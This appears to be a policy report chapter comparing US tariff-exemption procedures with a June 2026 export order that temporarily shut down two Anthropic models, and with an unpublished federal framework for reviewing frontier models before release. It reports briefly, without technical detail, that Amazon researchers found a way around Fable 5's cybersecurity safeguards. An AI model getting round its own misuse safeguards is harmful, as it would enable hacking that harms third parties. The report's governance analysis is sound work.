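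None of this proves that an objector obtained a decision through payment or persuasion, and the later audit detected no fraud. But the department had no record of the meetings, so it couldn't show that they had been harmless. In November 2019 BIS told its staff to document and publish all communications with interested parties about the merits of a request. The inspector general did not test whether staff complied.

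The 2021 audit examined 115 contested requests, 100 chosen at random and 15 because they seemed riskier. In 67 of them, or 58 per cent, the ITA had not recorded why it thought domestic supply was sufficient. In 47, it recommended refusal even though the objector had left out required information or given incomplete answers. Objectors were supposed to be able to make the product within eight weeks, but in 37 cases the evidence on that point was contradictory.

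Some individual cases were worse than the totals suggest. Two of the ITA's technical experts concluded that an objector's welded pipe could not replace the seamless pipe an applicant needed. The ITA recommended refusal anyway, and its officials could not explain why. Another applicant said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate after BIS refused its requests, even though the objector's product was still in quality trials. BIS also changed the stated reasons for some refusals after posting them, without telling anyone.

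The department replied that the Office of Inspector General had relied on limited and dated evidence, and that no law required it to record internal staff advice. It accepted most of the recommendations but rejected two. It would not assess objectors' overall plant capacity, and it would not let experts seek further information from companies, because selective contact could compromise impartiality. The concern about impartiality is reasonable, though a formal written question with a published answer would largely address it. The ITA redesigned its recommendation memo to include a rationale, and the department said it would attach the memo to BIS's published decision.

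GAO found that Commerce missed its own deadlines in about three quarters of cases, took more than a year over 841 of them and had a backlog of 28,000. Contested requests took 270 days on average, against a target of 106. Commerce also rejected over 19,000 requests for errors or missing information without finding out why so many applicants made mistakes. It agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations.

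Applicants who were refused an exemption could challenge the decision in court. In *JSW Steel (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2020), the US Court of International Trade sent a set of refusals back to the Commerce Department and ordered it to explain how it had completed its record of the case. The 2018 export-control statute, however, bars most such suits over chip licences.

### Donations and the tariffs on Chinese goods

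Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political connections affected the Trade Representative's decisions on tariff exemptions for Chinese goods. They matched 7,015 of the 52,747 applications to publicly traded companies with complete data. The Trade Representative had approved 14.6 per cent of those 7,015.

They measured a company's connections by how much it spent on lobbying and how much its political action committee, which channels employees' donations to candidates, gave to each party. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, to reduce the chance that companies had donated in order to get exemptions. They divided each amount by the company's total assets so that size alone would not make a company look connected. They then estimated how the probability of approval changed with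 each amount, holding constant the product type, industry and company features such as profitability.

An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, was associated with a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the probability of approval. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.4-point fall, and one in lobbying spending with a 2.2-point rise. For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation is about $60,000 to Republicans, $18,000 to Democrats or $100,000 on lobbying. An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, so if the link is causal, the extra $60,000 bought an expected gain of about $2 million per application. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 approvals on top of the 928 that would otherwise have occurred, after subtracting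 those that companies lost by supporting Democrats.

The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbying can help a company honestly, by giving officials useful information, but it is much harder to see why donating to Democrats would make its application weaker on the merits.

The researchers tested several other explanations. China had aimed its retaliation at Republican areas, so officials might have been protecting companies there, but the effect of donations remained when the researchers left out companies from solidly Republican states. It also remained when they left out the industries that gave most to Republicans, and when they accounted for the number of people a company employed. The effect of lobbying was less robust and lost statistical significance when they compared companies within the same state.

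The closest comparison used 1,836 applications in which several companies had applied under the same customs code and received different decisions. Donations to Democrats still clearly hurt an applicant's chances, while the benefit of donations to Republicans was only marginally significant. A single code can cover several products, so these applicants were similar but not identical.

Some results don't fit a simple story of payment for favours. Companies that hired lobbyists with links to the Trump administration did better, but donors to Trump's inauguration did not. The figures on the official criteria also conflict. The paper reports that officials "virtually never" approved products covered by Made in China 2025, China's industrial plan, which would make that criterion the strongest influence on the outcome. But its table of averages puts 62 per cent of the approved applications in that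 category, so at least one of these must be wrong. The estimates for donations don't depend on which is wrong, because they barely change when the model excludes the category. In a Cato Institute research brief, the authors also caution that their findings cover a single administration.

### The test on steel and aluminium

Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 steel and aluminium exemption requests and found no statistically significant link between approval and donations or lobbying. Objections and a lack of domestic production explained the decisions well. They had expected this because the metals programme had more oversight, including an inspector general, and invited public comment.

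The test is too imprecise to show that openness kept politics out of the exemption decisions. The study's online appendix, also titled *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), gives the estimates for the metals. In the table below, a positive estimate means that donations were associated with a higher chance of approval.

| | Chinese goods | Steel and aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Trade Representative | BIS |
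| Applications in the sample | 7,015 | 14,671 |
| Share approved | 14.6 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Estimate for donations to Republicans | 0.058 | 0.064 |
| Estimate for donations to Democrats | −0.181 | −0.257 |
| Statistically significant | Both | Neither |

The estimates for the two programmes have the same signs and similar sizes, though they are only roughly comparable across samples. The margin of error on the Republican estimate for metals is about 0.65 either way, ten times the estimate, so favouritism on the scale found for Chinese goods could have gone undetected.

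The test also covers only what applicants gave and spent on politics. The study did not measure what objectors gave or spent, although the unrecorded influence that worried the inspector general in the metals programme came largely from them.

### What carries over to AI approvals

Researchers could measure the effect of donations only because the applications and decisions were public. They matched company names, product codes and outcomes from government websites to campaign-finance records. They cannot do the same for the chip licences, which are confidential.

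But publication did not prevent favouritism. The exemption files on Chinese goods were public too, and investors seem to have recognised the favouritism. Shares in companies whose donations leaned least towards Republicans rose by about 2 per cent over five days when they won an exemption, while shares in those whose donations leaned most towards Republicans hardly moved, presumably because investors already expected them to win.

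Approvals of frontier models will be too few for this kind of study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.9-point difference in approval rates from a base of 14.6 per cent, a study would need about 1,400 applications from connected companies and as many from unconnected ones. A gate that handled 10 models a year would take 280 years to receive that many. The inspector general's method would still work, because an auditor can read ten files as easily as 115, but it depends on officials having written down their reasons and their meetings. Those records matter more for a small gate than for a large one, because a small gate has too few applications for the statistical test.

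It is harder to say whether favouritism would be more or less common with AI. The press and rival developers would study every decision on a frontier model, whereas hardly anyone notices a ruling on one grade of steel pipe. But each decision would be worth far more to the applicant, and a leading developer's chief executive can lobby the President in person, as Nvidia's did over chips. We therefore can't infer much about AI from the size of the donation effect, though the study shows that officials can apply published criteria and still favour their party's supporters.

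The objection procedure is a more direct warning for AI approvals. An agency reviewing AI models might reasonably invite comments from other developers, since they have much of the expertise. But those developers would gain from a refusal, so the agency would need to test their claims, which the ITA often failed to do when it reviewed objections to tariff exemptions.

### The tariff programmes on the four yardsticks

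Once the objection period had closed, an applicant for a metals exclusion could make a fair guess at the result, but not at the date of the decision. The rules also kept changing. The Mercatus Center's *Troubling Relief* counts four distinct periods of the programme by December 2020, and GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) found that Commerce had changed its procedures in 2020 without updating public guidance from June 2019. In 2025 the administration reversed the system, and Commerce began asking companies that compete with imports to suggest products to add to the tariffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Steel Importers Battle Their Competitors for Tariff Relief*.

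The programme for Chinese goods did badly at resisting capture and lobbying. For metals, the statistics are inconclusive, but the unrecorded meetings are a bad sign. The 2025 change lets domestic producers act first, which is close to what Stigler's theory predicts they would want. The American Iron and Steel Institute (2025) and other industry groups wrote to thank Trump for raising the steel tariffs to 50 per cent, extending them to more goods made from steel, and taking a "strong stand" against exclusions for individual products.

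The metals programme protected business secrets in a way that was somewhat unfair to applicants, who had to rebut evidence they could not see. In 66 of the 115 audited cases, objectors said they had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary of it, and BIS refused all 66 exemption requests. BIS required summaries when companies submitted confidential material in later rounds, so it could have required them from the start.

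The tariffs were meant to revive domestic production, and the exclusions to spare manufacturers that had no domestic source. The Economic Policy Institute's *Why Global Steel Surpluses* argues that nearly 108,000 exclusions by July 2020 undermined the tariffs. That count probably overstates the damage, since GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small share of the quantities BIS approved. The audit also makes it likely that some companies paid tariffs on products they could not buy at home. Commerce was poorly placed to judge the balance between these effects, because when GAO examined the programme in 2020, the department had not documented the results of any review of the tariffs' effects.

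## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The tariff programmes left thousands of public files for economists and auditors to study, but the Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models in a private letter, and its wording is public only because journalists obtained copies. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that no earlier US export control had forced a company to withdraw a commercial AI model, as opposed to hardware. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

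### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought this kind of model too disruptive for general release under any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

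Government officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had also approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required their approval, so it isn't clear what the approval committed them to.

Officials then learned from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before providing either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located.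 The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order did not ban Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access.

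It is unclear how much warning Anthropic had before the letter. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. Reuters reported that the administration contacted the company that same Friday, so any warning may have come only hours before the order.

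### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter named a legal category of risk but gave no facts that put these models in it, so two press accounts that seem to conflict are both right in a sense. Reuters reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness and no specific details of the security concern.

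The inclusion of Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to explain. According to Anthropic, the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had few such safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. That concern would fit a letter about foreign military intelligence much better, though it may have played no part in the order.

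### Partial permission and withdrawal

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

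On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He called these organisations trusted partners, meaning the government had cleared them for early access to a restricted model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials based their decision on who the users were, since they can vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

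Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. These terms resemble a mitigation agreement, in which a company accepts conditions in return for security approval. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the order.

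Nobody outside the talks knows which change persuaded him. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the new classifier can't explain much of his decision. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June gave another condition, that the models stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On X, Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Which change persuaded him matters to other developers because they can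 fix their own safeguards but not the government's security systems.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The first was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It restricts exports that the exporter knows will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and certain other countries. It also lets BIS send an is-informed letter, the private notice it had earlier used for chips, when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users. Lutnick's order covered every foreign national in every country, including allies.

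Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm found no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person. The government could answer that a rule limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because internet users can hide their location or pass on their access. This is a fair argument for a broader rule, but it would apply to almost anything online, and it depends on evidence that narrower checks would fail.

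Lutnick's second authority was a section of the 2018 export-control statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). It requires the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the text on FindLaw allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". That wording fits the June letter well, but it applies to technology that the government has already identified through a separate process, which must include a public comment period. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

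Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). He was distinguishing is-informed letters from licence applications, which other departments review. That may be a complete answer under the military-intelligence regulation, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology provision. The general exemption of export controls from public comment doesn't obviously remove that provision's comment period, because the period is part of the export-control statute itself.

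### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if both provisions applied, they would cover only exports and similar transfers. In the simplest case, exporting means sending something out of the country. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export". If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled design to a French colleague, that counts as an export to France.

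The meaning of "release" is therefore crucial. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code or its weights (the billions of numbers that make it work).

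Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

| Thing controlled | People affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick's letter did not single out any answers |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

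A control on the weights fits the law best, but it could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The letter covered all use of the model, which is the control with the weakest legal case. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

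The government would probably reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If that works, access to the answers gradually transfers some of the technology. The argument has some force against Anthropic in particular, because the company has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models this way. But the Harvard Law Review essay draws a close parallel that favours Anthropic. The regulations don't treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, with a foreign person as a deemed export, even though programmers can laboriously work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on everyday use by foreigners.

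A second possible reply is that the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon could qualify. The user receives the answer, so this reply avoids the difficulty over "release". The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick named the models, not any category of answer, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would then require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

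Export rules don't apply to software that is already widely available to the public, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception a plausible way out for Fable 5. The exception reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The law behind US financial sanctions bars controls on "informational materials" for the same reason, but that limit doesn't bind BIS when it acts under the export-control statute. A court would also have had to decide whether a model or its answers count as information in the relevant sense, which remains an open question.

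### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed suit in Washington on 23 June. It is an American company, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that the government had gone beyond what the export-control statute and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

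Legion would have faced the same obstacle as the textile maker Esquel, which lost its challenge to BIS because it couldn't show a breach of a clear and mandatory command. The comment period in the emerging-technology provision looks more like such a command than anything Esquel cited. The judge would probably have deferred to the government on the security risk. But the meaning of "export" is a question of law, and BIS's own opinions supported Legion on it.

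The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short order is hard to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules and use the same legal theory again later.

### Urgent risk or arbitrary act

Officials had a serious case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and anyone could sign up. If a hostile intelligence service had used it to break into a power company or a bank, nobody could have undone the damage, whereas Anthropic could switch a model back on at any time. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler denied that BIS had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He told the House committee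 that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

Critics reply that the order did nothing about equally capable tools. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If so, Chinese intelligence officers did not need to divert Fable 5 for this purpose, because they could use a domestic model. Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with the report and access to the models can check its claim. The government has published no test results that contradict it.

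Some critics suspect that officials were punishing the company. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that allies of the administration denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute.

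The evidence for a grudge is mixed. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. That makes Amazon more credible than the steel producers who objected to their customers' tariff exemptions, although it doesn't show that the weakness was serious. Lutnick also lifted the order fairly soon. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only developer under pressure. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. Hostility may explain the difference, and so may Anthropic's reported refusal to act voluntarily.

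Rozenshtein takes a middle position. Writing before the letter became public, he thought the facts were unclear and the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but he called the order "standardless" and wanted Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. Four House members from both parties likewise accepted the need to protect national security in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), but asked the Commerce Department twelve questions about its evidence and procedure.

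In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet those criteria, and that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to every developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism, in an essay published days before the letter, which suggests that the company's support for fair procedure was not only a reaction to losing its main product. When access returned, the company added that the rules should be law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

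### What published criteria would have changed

No list of criteria would have prevented someone from finding a weakness after launch. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that developers can't yet build a model that nobody can misuse, so a criterion that demanded perfect safeguards would rule out all useful frontier models. A workable test has to distinguish minor weaknesses from serious ones.

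Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a weakness on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How little skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

On the first question, the Amazon finding would score low if Anthropic's tests are right and high if Sacks is right. The two sides would still disagree, but technicians could settle the disagreement by running the same tests on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The June letter didn't require anyone to make that comparison. The House members asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. A published test would have forced officials to answer that question before they acted.

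The largest developers are also writing the proposal, and they have an interest in a threshold that their own models would pass, a weakness that Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. The proposal doesn't set a threshold, so an agency that adopted it would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

Published criteria might have done more to narrow the order than to prevent it. A rule that tied the remedy to the danger could have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 online while it blocked the reported technique. It could have treated Mythos 5 separately, as a question of which organisations had access. It could also have specified what Anthropic had to fix to end the restriction. The House members also asked what the company had to fix, who would decide, and how long it would take.

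The government already had a partial template for such a rule in its regulations. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could have used classification 0Y521, a published holding category for new technologies, to announce the technical features that concerned it. An official could still have sent an emergency letter on the Friday and published the classification later, as BIS did when it followed its 2022 letter to Nvidia with a public rule. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had also included a published category for the weights of advanced models.

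### The order on the four yardsticks

Anthropic could hardly have predicted the order. It had shared the model with government testers, reportedly had their approval, and was using safeguards that CAISI later praised. There was also no published threshold for it to check. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary review process that Trump had set up by executive order. Other developers still don't know what finding would lead BIS to use those tools.

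The order was very open to influence. It began with a private company's warning and ended after private negotiations, in which Lutnick, the Cabinet secretary who had imposed it, decided when to lift it. He could also add or remove trusted partners as he chose, and a place on that list was very valuable to any company that wanted the strongest hacking model for its own defence. This doesn't prove favouritism, but as with the unrecorded meetings over steel tariffs, officials who acted properly would have trouble proving that they had.

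Secrecy kept the details of the technique out of the press coverage, which was worthwhile. But the letter reached Reuters and Bloomberg within days, and Anthropic described the alleged weakness in general terms on the night of the shutdown. The government could also have given a general description without helping an attacker, and this would have spared allies and customers much of the guesswork.

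The order worked as an emergency measure, because both models were offline within hours. Whether it stopped anything dangerous depends on the disputed comparison with other models. If officials were right about the weakness, they gained 18 days in which Anthropic repaired it and they could strengthen their own systems. If Anthropic was right, the order took away two of the best tools defenders had for finding flaws in their own software, without reducing what attackers could do. The repair also has a lasting drawback, since the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

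## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials a milder way to examine frontier models. Under the order, developers may show the government their most capable models before release, but they don't have to. Officials finished the detailed framework by the end of July and have refused to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from the order itself, leaks to reporters and a list of withheld documents that the government produced in a lawsuit.

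### The text of the order

Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Its third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to produce a secret set of tests and a voluntary framework for developers.

The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The tests and the threshold are classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

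Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners that will get it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on the next stage, when trusted partners have the model and the public does not, although news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

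The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, which is narrower than a promise not to require licences. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Lutnick's use of export controls against Anthropic did not contradict the order. Under a further clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days.

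The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models narrowly. The order's wording leaves one gap because the tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### The cancelled signing

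The administration had considered a stricter review. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May on a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments used. By the time an order was ready to sign, it contained a voluntary review with a 90-day window.

The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then canceled it hours beforehand. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly derailed it. Their most prominent public objection was that review would slow American developers in the race with China. They also worried that a voluntary system could become a licensing requirement. Trump signed a revised order 12 days later, without the ceremony. It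 shortened the window to 30 days and kept the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

The shorter window is defensible because leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day wait could last longer than a model's time at the frontier. But the people who got the window shortened did so by telephone, and the review would cover some of them. If the White House had published the draft for comment, they could have made the same argument and others could have responded.

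The order also moved the main decision away from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The government had publicly announced CAISI's agreements with five leading developers, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo adds that the instruction came amid growing concern about the use of advanced models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. That concern could justify withholding some results, but CAISI had to suspend all its public reporting.

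### GPT-5.6 and other early reviews

OpenAI was the first developer to delay a general release under the new policy. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that sued for the framework, notes that there was no public order. The framework was also unfinished, since officials had another five weeks to write it.

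Within days, the US government and AI companies were discussing general terms. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the voluntary standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access at home and abroad. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was released to the public on 9 July after the government had worked closely with OpenAI.

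The restricted stage, for which the order sets no limit, had lasted 13 days. That is a modest delay, and giving defenders first access to a model that can find software flaws does some good. But the government did not publish what it had tested or what had satisfied it, so the next developer could not learn from OpenAI's experience.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Officials were still telling AI laboratories on 17 September which trusted partners they had cleared, according to the list of withheld documents. By then, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the top of the company's own cybersecurity risk scale. Astra is an obvious candidate for review, but the government has not said which models the framework covers.

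### What companies saw in August

The administration said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

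The next day, officials presented the final text to a group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported in September that nobody could scan or photograph it, so even those companies were relying on memory.

People briefed on the meeting described the framework's main terms to Axios. It covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national-security risk, but it doesn't define the last two conditions. One source said the definition was basically the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The classified tests may contain a precise threshold, but that would help only developers that officials had briefed.

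Companies should submit a version of the model close to the one they plan to release, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access is a substantial demand because developers use unreleased models in their own work. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that earlier governance proposals often neglected this internal use.

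The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and by its terms does not restrict them after release. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might include open models later. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view because review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall an open model once people have copied it.

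Commercial influence is one possible explanation for the exemption. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the presentation. As with the chip licences, the timing is weak evidence because Huang lobbied so often. There is also a policy reason. Strong open models from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba would escape an American review, as a lobbyist noted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Reviewing American open models could therefore burden American developers without keeping the capability from anyone. That reasoning holds only while the Chinese models are about as capable as the American ones.

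### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It requested the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority, both for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, which the same executive order created as a government clearinghouse for software weaknesses. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

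Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to expedite its requests. The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". This was plausible, since the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) had reported processing 65 requests in the second quarter of the fiscal year, with a backlog of 239. The science office told Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route. BIS and the Treasury did not respond within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite a request.

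On 1 September Protect Democracy sued and asked a federal court in Washington to order the agencies to release the records by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that a secret framework prevents the usual checks on government: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." It adds that companies left out of the scheme can't find out why, and the public can't tell whether officials grant early access on security grounds or as a favour. According to the filings, the request was urgent because California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and each new model could be reviewed under the framework before anyone had read its terms.

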